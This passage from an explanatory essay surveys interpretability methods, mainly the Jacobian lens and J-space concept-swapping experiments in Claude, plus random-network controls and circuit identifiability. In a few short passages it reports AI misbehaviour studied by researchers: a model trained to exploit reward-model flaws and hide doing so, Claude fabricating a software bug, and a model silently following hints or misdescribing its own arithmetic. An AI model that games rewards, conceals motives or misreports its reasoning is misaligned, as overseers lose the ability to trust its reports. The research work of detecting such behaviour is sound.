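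NLAs have a clearer advantage when the important information is missing from the prompt. Researchers have trained models to conceal a secret word, such as "moon". In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and had an NLA describe the difference. They recovered the word for most of the models. A reader could not have found the word in the prompt, and the NLA was built for the original model, which had no secret word, so the word must have come from the activations.

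Anthropic's own test of this kind is harder to interpret. It used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that outside researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same altered model, which had been trained on documents about those flaws. It could have recalled the flaws from its own parameters, just as the verbalisers that Li and colleagues tested filled in facts that the target lacked. That would matter little for finding the motive, but it would make the description less reliable as a reading of the activation.

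## Reading concepts a model uses but does not write

An NLA's descriptions come from a second language model, which can add things that were never in the activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids that risk because it uses only the model under study. It produces a ranked list of words instead of sentences. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words it lists often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

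### From a small nudge to a list of words

The J-lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text.

1. **Nudge an activation.** Change the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions.
2. **Measure the effect.** If the nudge is small enough, its effect on the last layer is proportional to its size. A matrix called the Jacobian records how each number in the last layer's stream at position $t'$ responds to each number in $h_{\ell,t}$. (In practice, researchers calculate this matrix directly instead of trying out nudges.)
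3. **Average.** Average the matrices over starting positions, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 ordinary texts. If $L$ is the last layer, the result is

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t \le t'}{\operatorname{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

4. **Score the words.** Multiply an activation by $J_\ell$, rescale it and apply $W_U$, the matrix with which the model turns its own last layer into token scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

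$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The averaging separates a concept from what the model does with it in one prompt. Suppose a nudge in a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in all 1,000 texts, and raises "eight" by 5 only in the ten texts about counting legs. The averages are 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

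An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the activation, without $J_\ell$. This assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, which is roughly true of late layers but not of earlier ones. On a prompt with Mars as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but in the first 58% of the layers it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the J-lens found that step more often than the logit lens, though the margin was modest for two-step factual questions.

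Later papers examined mathematically what the average captures. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the readout as an expectation over the model's future outputs, made up of short-range predictions and a small number of concepts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" directions, along which small changes grow consistently as they pass through the network. If so, the lens should tend to miss a concept whose effects vary between contexts, because averaging will mostly cancel them out.

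### How much the J-space holds

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than there are dimensions in the residual stream, so in large enough combinations they could make up any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few vectors can make up:

$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

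Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$, and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point, and the remainder is the rest of the activation.

By this definition, the J-space is small. In the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, around 25 vectors are active at a typical position, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. In earlier layers the readouts are mostly noise, and in later layers they just show the next token.

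Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readouts showed only about six of the words it had already read at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readouts once it had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens can only show as many animal names.

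The contents can also be unrelated to what the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

### Swapping a spider for an ant

A readout like this doesn't prove that the model uses the "nine" to get to the "seven". The "nine" might reflect the computation without contributing to it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test for this, the researchers swapped one concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match.

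Their prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then placed the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$, calculated how much of each the activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

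The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ of $V$ recovers the two amounts $c$ from the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit removes 4.5 units of "spider" and adds 4.5 of "ant". It doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors.

The model now answered 6. Almost any disturbance might have stopped it from answering 8, but few would have made it give the number of legs on an ant. A successful swap is therefore much stronger evidence than a readout, because the researchers predict a specific new answer that the model should give only if it uses the concept to work it out.

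In tests on many questions, swapping the unspoken concept (such as the animal) took effect earlier than swapping the answer (such as the number), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the first swap doesn't change the answer directly, as it would if the "spider" vector contained a little of the "8" vector, because then both swaps should take effect at the same depth. On 50 two-step questions, with the replacement concept chosen at random from the same category, swapping the unspoken concept produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

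Arithmetic provides a more specific test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped 42 for 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers because different steps remained. There was also a "doubled" concept, and swapping it for "tripled" gave 70 as well. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result entering the space.

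In another experiment, the researchers tested the same edit, replacing "France" with "China", on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia, so all three questions must draw on the same representation of the country. This is good evidence that the model has a concept it can use in more than one way. The potemkin tests could assess this only from the model's answers.

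The full experiment, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, had mixed results. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for words like "three". We can't tell which from a failed swap, so a failure is much weaker evidence than a success.

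### Which concepts a model can report

The injection experiments showed that models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have added to their activations. To investigate which part of the activation makes this possible, Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought. The model's most likely guess was then "elephant". When they injected the "lightning" vector while the model was reading the question, it named lightning instead. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. Because the reply already claimed a detection, this tests whether the model can name a concept, but not whether it would notice one unprompted.

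They then split each concept vector made by Lindsey's method into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each in a swap. In one task, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions, for which they derived the concept vectors differently. The last column below gives the results for the remainder when they also held the relevant J-space contents at their original values.

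| Share of swaps that worked | J-lens vector | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the chosen item (new item among the top five answers) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The result in the first row follows partly from the method. J-lens vectors are defined as directions that make the model more likely to write a word, so the remainder left after removing them should rarely make the model write that word. The second row is more informative because the new answer there is not the swapped word. In both tasks, most of the remainder's small effect disappeared when the remainder could not change the J-space.

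Injection gave a similar result. The model named the concept almost as often from the J-space part as from the pure J-lens vector, but rarely from the remainder, even at several times the strength. The researchers also switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at passing J-space contents from one position to another. The model then named injected concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off random heads did not reduce the rate. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so someone reading that text would hardly notice the loss.

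A model that says it detects no injected concept may still have that concept in its activations, outside the J-space. Concepts can also be active outside the J-space without any injection. The researchers removed the J-space part of a probe for tense. A past-tense sentence strongly activated what remained of the probe, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When they told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens ranking, but the corresponding probe's activation barely changed.

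This may also help explain why Claude misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. If the answer reaches the J-space without the method, the model can report the answer but has to get its account of the method from somewhere else, such as a textbook. The misdescribed sum and the J-space arithmetic come from different models, so the evidence is indirect. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit and cite Claude's addition as an example, but say that the evidence is not yet sufficient.

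### Fluent text without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues found that a single edit affected what a model could say about a text but not how it wrote. They showed the model a passage in Spanish, gave it a task, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the positions of the question.

- **Naming the language.** The model answered "French" instead of "Spanish".
- **Using the language's identity.** Asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".
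- **Continuing the passage.** It went on writing fluent Spanish.
- **Spotting a foreign sentence.** When the researchers had inserted a French sentence, it still noticed the change of language.

The results were similar across eight passages. The passages themselves were unedited, so the model could have looked back and found Spanish there in every task, but it did so only when continuing the text or checking it for a foreign sentence. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four kinds of task, so someone with only the readouts would have wrongly concluded that the model was using the same representation each time.

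A model can also bring information into the J-space when someone asks for it. Claude has to track how many characters it has written to break lines at the right column, but the lens showed no numbers while it did so. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. Asking a model about its process can change what is in the J-space, so the contents during its answer are a poor guide to what was there while it worked.

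In the broadest test, the researchers removed the J-space from the model's processing by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They spared the vector for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the words it was about to write. They compared light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers.

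In the heavy version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. But at most positions in ordinary text, the deletion disturbed the next-token prediction much less than it did on these questions, and the model still wrote fluently. Its scores on other tasks fell into two groups:

- **Little or no change, even in the heavy version:** multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a given passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and picking the odd one out.
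- **Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact:** two-step questions, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options.

The model remained good at recognising a fact among several options or finding it in a text, but the trivia result shows that it did much worse when it had to produce the fact itself. Anthropic's summary is therefore too broad when it lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive.

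Two results are difficult to explain if the deletion simply damages the model and harder tasks suffer more. Scores on the multiple-choice questions held up, although some of those questions are hard. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better after the deletion if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have held in the J-space.

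The unaffected tasks are weaker evidence, because other parts of the model may have taken over from the J-space.

Fluency is therefore poor evidence that a model can reason in several steps without writing them down. The altered model stayed fluent but lost almost all of this ability. The intact model had worked out from context the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, while the altered one wrote a plausible but generic continuation. A reader who noticed only the grammar and style would probably have missed the damage, but a few two-step questions would have revealed it. The experiment doesn't show that the intact model's usual explanations lack reasoning, since that model has a working J-space.

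### Flatter descriptions of experience

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space contents while models described their own experience. They deleted the ten most active vectors from an earlier, narrower range of layers, because a broader deletion tended to make the replies incoherent. A language model graded each reply on three yes-or-no questions about experiential language.

With their activations altered, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently about their own processing when asked for their stream of consciousness, but in a detached, mechanical way. Their scores fell sharply, while other changes of the same size to their activations had little effect. The scores fell less when the researchers asked directly what it was like to be the model. In the unaltered models' streams of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the positions and layers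 measured, and "feeling" at 17%.

The same thing happened when the models described other people. When asked to imagine someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years, the altered models wrote something more like a log of events. Their short stories also contained less experiential language, though their quality fell only slightly. The J-space seems to support writing about anyone's experience, including that of imaginary people. The flatter self-descriptions therefore don't show that the deletion removed an experience the model had been reporting, since it also flattened the description of an imaginary person, who had no experience to remove.

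The paper takes no position on whether models feel anything. It compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory that says information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. In the external commentary, researchers from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has found. But they distinguish access to information from felt experience, and remain very uncertain about whether models have felt experience.

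### Replications in other models

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the paper before publication. Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and led the study of modular addition. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he says he is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expresses no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

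Nanda and two junior researchers also built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts. (Anthropic's own tests had found that ten work almost as well as 1,000.) Their results were mixed:

- Swapping a concept had a weak effect on what the model reported, in the expected direction.
- Instructions to hold a concept in mind had moderate success.
- The tests on multilingual prompts and on misspelled words replicated.
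- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda says that this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.
- On two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken concept worked, but swapping the answer itself always worked better.

The last result matters most because the same comparison supports the two-step account in Claude. If "France" and "Paris" have similar representations, swapping France may change the answer directly, without any second step. Nanda thinks the Qwen questions were too easy and included many such pairs. There is therefore good evidence that Claude reasons through an unspoken concept, but not yet that Qwen does.

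The Qwen work also produced a finding that isn't in Anthropic's paper. Some Chinese tokens express a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean", and the lens showed these on puns, crossword clues, lines of poetry and gibberish. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally identified the pun, but in one altered run it praised eggs as nutritious. The result is preliminary, and deleting the tokens instead had little effect. Still, this may be the closest anyone has come to finding an internal state that matches "I'm confused", at least in the narrow sense of not yet having worked out what a sentence means.

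An attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, failed. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worse at this in Claude, but they don't consider it a defect, because they want the lens to reveal concepts the model is using rather than its next word. In GPT-2, however, the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, even though it averages over later positions, which should have helped. The attempt did not test whether the lens could find unspoken steps, and GPT-2 may be too weak to have many. The result is a good reason to check the lens on each new model, but it doesn't contradict the swaps in Claude.

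*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that in the later middle layers of Minerva-7B, a small open model, the J-lens found 25 words that the model was suppressing, slightly more than the 21 found by the logit lens. Removing the direction for a false assumption corrected 11 answers, while removing random or unrelated directions corrected none. But the edit also made the reply worse in 3 of 25 cases, and the study concludes that the lens is more useful for reading activations than for changing them.

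### Misses and false alarms

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so the lens can show only "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this by averaging the model's activations just before it would write a given word. Using these vectors, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German. But this version of the lens sometimes showed the final answer without the steps before it.

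A list of words also doesn't show how they fit together. "Fake" appeared both when Claude recognised that someone had fabricated the search results it was reading and when Claude was fabricating a software bug itself, and only the surrounding text distinguishes the two. In the case of the rigged tool that returned 492, the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result came back, so the word can't have been a reaction to that result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the instruction that the user would not see the tool's output, but someone looking for deception could easily have read it as a plan to deceive.

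Nanda expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, and he recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses. The experiments themselves give reason to expect some misses, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does. In the case of the Russian reply, the lens also missed something the NLA had reported, showing nothing Russian before the word "vodka". Nobody knows for certain which method was right, because the test used the NLA's findings as the correct answers.

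The best figures on false positives come from a reader's comment under Nanda's review. The commenter used the J-lens to detect when Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple method based on the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter counts as chance, although the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies slightly above 0.5.

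## What an inspection must show before it is believed

Testing a method on inputs with nothing to find, as the commenter did with the J-lens, is an old precaution. The best-known example in neuroscience is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it pictures of people in social situations. A type of analysis common at the time found active spots in its brain.

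A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If a volume with no real response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, about 130 will pass by luck. The researchers in the salmon study were arguing that analyses should correct for the number of tests. When they made that correction, no active clusters remained. *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, points out that people often misread the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable.

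The same arithmetic applies to a search through a model's features. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a connection with entanglement, none of them has one, and the threshold is p < 0.001. The expected number of hits is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10,$$

and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or more than 99.99%. With the 30 million features of the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the search would produce about 30,000 false hits. Someone who then read the texts that activated them could probably think of a story for a few.

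The researcher can keep the chance of any false hit at about 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.000005. Or they can retest the ten hits on new texts, where an average of only 0.01 hits would pass again.

### Convincing results from untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. In one of their own experiments, the researchers trained probes on BERT, an early Google language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then gave the network random parameters 100 times and trained new probes each time. The probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than those on the random versions at any layer.

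Unlike the salmon's brain, which held no information about the pictures, a random network's activations do hold information about the text. The word "terrible" produces the same starting numbers every time, and random layers scramble those numbers without erasing them, so a probe can learn to recognise the word. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this result, because the probe's success is real. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from that success that the network had computed the sentiment.

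A comparison with random networks shows how much training added. For place names, Méloux and colleagues found that a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the starting numbers of Pythia-160M, a small open model, before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the gap was clear by the end of the network, so the trained layers had added something to the map, but most of it was there before the first layer. The probes that recovered longitude and latitude from Llama-2 need the same comparison.

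Methods that search for features have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder, the tool researchers used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature, rebuilds each activation from a few features chosen from a long learned list. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on normal and randomised Pythia models. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. They fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave every token new random starting numbers each time it appeared, so that even repeated words had nothing in common.

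The features themselves were different, though. In random networks they mostly responded to one token or a handful, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Features usually get higher scores when they are easy to describe, so one that responds only to the word *bridge* can score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four designs each rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction can therefore come from the wrong parts, as it did for the NLA that learned from false sentences.

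They also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some of the parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test that edits the model through its features. But one of the baselines was not very random. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction that moves this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target it was initially orthogonal to, so it can still learn a lot. The result does show that the standard scores don't distinguish a well-chosen list of features from a much cruder one.

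Even two normal autoencoders may find different features in the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values, and just 30% of the features matched in one test on Llama 3 8B. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model "truly" uses.

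The results from random networks undermine the inference from "this feature is easy to describe" to "the model uses this concept". They don't undermine the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones, because a random network has no correct answer to change.

### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

A finding can pass the comparison with random networks and still be one of many that fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could, in principle, determine its value uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of networks, using a very small example.

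A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. One researcher switches off $B$, sees that the output is still right and concludes that $A$ does the work. Another switches off $A$ and concludes that $B$ does. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. The researchers need to force a neuron to a value it would not normally have:

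| Test | Network's output | "Only A matters" predicts | "Only B matters" predicts | "Either is enough" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two tests cannot distinguish between the explanations, but the last two rule out all but one. Adding tests can shorten the list of perfect explanations and never lengthens it, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests will shorten it.

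The list of rival explanations can be long. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. When run alone, 85 different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each part had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Counting the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation inflates this number. The number also fell when the researchers trained networks on several tasks at once, up to four, perhaps because a network doing more tasks has fewer spare parts.

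Different circuits in a language model can account for the same behavior. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one experiment, the conclusion about the same neurons depended entirely on whether the researchers set them to zero or gave them values from other inputs.

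Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which tests count, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will score a mismatch. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's response to } q,\ \text{response that } e \text{ predicts})\big],$$

where $q$ is a test and $D$ measures the mismatch. If the four tests in the table count equally, "only A matters" and "only B matters" each have an error of 0.25, and "either is enough" has an error of 0. If several explanations tie, the researchers should report all of them. If even the best one has a large error, they have considered the wrong kinds of explanation.

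They should also repeat the whole procedure on random networks and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{random networks tested}}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test doesn't have to take much compute. Twenty random networks are enough for a $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the real one, and some of the controls need only one run of the model.

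Some people reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one to be useful. Physicists can describe a pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. If an account of a circuit lets engineers predict and change what a model does, they may not care about the 84 alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* takes this reply seriously, and for many purposes it seems right. But it holds only within the range of tests the account has passed. An engineer who believed that "only $A$ matters" and removed $A$ to stop the network from outputting 1 would see no change. The account's usefulness also has to be compared with that of a random explanation, which might be just as useful.

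### What finding would count as understanding

A circuit that passes all these checks is a real part of how the model works, but it could still be a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding and cite internal evidence for each.

The first is conceptual understanding, which connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It responded to the bridge in many languages and in pictures, but a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general could do the same, so the researchers also checked that it reached its highest values only for this bridge. Together with the effect of turning the feature up, this is good evidence that the model has a single representation of the bridge and that this representation influences what the model writes.

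The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. The best evidence comes from a small network trained only on lists of moves in Othello. One move can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly show a disc's colour. Researchers at first failed to find the board with linear probes for black and white. They succeeded when they probed for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. When they changed a disc in the activations, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

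Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so a plot of them resembles the board. This is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, earlier researchers had seen a fainter version of the same pattern in probes trained on random transformations of the moves. Vafa and colleagues' result also limits the claim, since the Othello networks they trained further often produced the wrong board. A network can use a board to choose moves without using it reliably for a new task.

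For the third tier, principled understanding, the clearest case is still the very small network that adds by turning around a circle.

A critic who thinks that meaning requires contact with the world, or consciousness, will accept all this evidence but deny that it concerns understanding. Other critics accept the definition but may object that a circuit learned in training is fixed, whereas people can discover a new principle when they meet a new problem. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a fixed circuit can still contain a grasp of a rule. They call this crystallised understanding and distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new rule on the spot. Puzzles with unfamiliar rules can test for fluid understanding, but a correct solution doesn't show what kind of mechanism produced it.

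Beckmann and Queloz take most seriously the objection that models run many different mechanisms at once. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other. In one study they cite, researchers found a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms responded to whether the content was believable and could outweigh that circuit. As a result, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruits. The Othello network also seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules were enough.

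People have this weakness too, and often accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle, and that our trust in human experts depends on this ability. Whether or not that is fair to models, the mixture of mechanisms in a model changes what an inspection should look for. Researchers who find a good circuit for entanglement still have to show that it was active when the model produced a particular explanation, and that it influenced the explanation more than the alternatives did.

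### Requirements for an inspection tool

The failures above, together with those of NLAs and the J-lens, suggest six requirements:

1. **Controls on untrained networks.** Researchers should run the tool on copies of the model with random parameters and count only the improvement over them.
2. **A comparison with a reader who has only the prompt.** As with NLAs, a true description may tell a good reader of the prompt nothing new. Random networks don't test for this, because they contain the words of the prompt but can't draw conclusions from them.
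3. **Interventions.** Changing the activation should produce a specific answer that the researchers predicted, and a random change of the same size should not.
4. **Known error rates, including for rare cases.** Suppose a tool detects a concept 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the concept is present in 100 of 10,000 passages, the tool finds 90 of them and flags 495 others, so only 15% of its reports are right.
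5. **A measure of what is left unexplained.** The share of variation that a tool rebuilds is not enough, as the artificial features showed. Researchers should also report how much of the behaviour their account fails to predict, and on which prompts.
6. **Successful predictions on new cases.** Researchers should choose these before they look at the results and include cases in which the model makes mistakes.

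A tool that meets none of these requirements can still be useful for finding ideas, which is why Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their rules. The requirements apply once someone presents an idea as a finding.

### A proposed inspection of an explanation of entanglement

The experiment proposed below would test whether a model that explains entanglement well also uses an internal signal for "entangled" when it works out an answer.

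1. **Prepare the states.** The researchers write descriptions of pairs of qubits in which no surface clue reveals the answer. The amplitudes 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 give an unentangled pair, and the same numbers in the order 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 give an entangled one. Minus signs should appear equally often in both groups.
2. **Find a signal.** They train a probe on half of the states, using activations from the end of each description, before the model has answered. They test it on the other half and repeat the procedure on 100 random copies of the model. Random copies should do badly here, because the answer depends on products of the amplitudes and not on any particular word.
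3. **Change the words.** New descriptions avoid "qubit", "entangled" and all the usual vocabulary. They might describe two "daxes", each of which shows "lum" or "vek", with a weight for every combination whose square gives its probability. The signal should still separate the two groups.
4. **Check what else activates it.** A pair of gloves in separate boxes is perfectly correlated but not entangled. Four amplitudes of 1/2 with a minus sign on the last give an entangled pair whose 0s and 1s show no correlation. A signal that responds to the gloves and misses the second pair is a signal for correlation.
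5. **Swap it.** While the model reads about an entangled pair, the researchers replace the signal with its value from an unentangled one, and then do the reverse. The text stays the same.

After each swap, they ask the model, in separate runs, to explain whether each qubit has a state of its own and to give the highest CHSH value the pair can reach. For real amplitudes, that value is $2\sqrt{1 + 4(ad-bc)^2}$, which is 2 for the unentangled pair above and about 2.22 for the entangled one. The swap towards 2.22 is the better test, because 2 is a famous limit that a confused model might give anyway. It will work only if the signal represents how entangled the pair is. A signal that represents only whether the pair is entangled would raise the answer above 2 without determining its value. The model should answer without writing out steps, which would let it recalculate everything from the prompt.

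The prompt-only comparison should include states that the model often gets wrong. A capable reader can multiply the amplitudes and predict every correct answer, so on easy states the probe can't improve on the reader's predictions. The researchers should test whether the signal predicts the model's mistakes better than the reader does.

| Explanation | CHSH answer | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
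| Changes | Changes as predicted | Both depend on the signal, so on this point the explanation is faithful |
| Changes | Stays the same | The signal affects how the model talks about entanglement, and the calculation uses something else |
| Stays the same | Changes as predicted | The calculation uses the signal, and the explanation comes from elsewhere, as when Claude said it carried the one |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model doesn't use the signal, another mechanism took over, or the researchers changed the wrong thing |

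The last possible outcome, that random changes have the same effects as the swap, would be the least informative. None of these readings would hold, and the researchers would only have disturbed the model.

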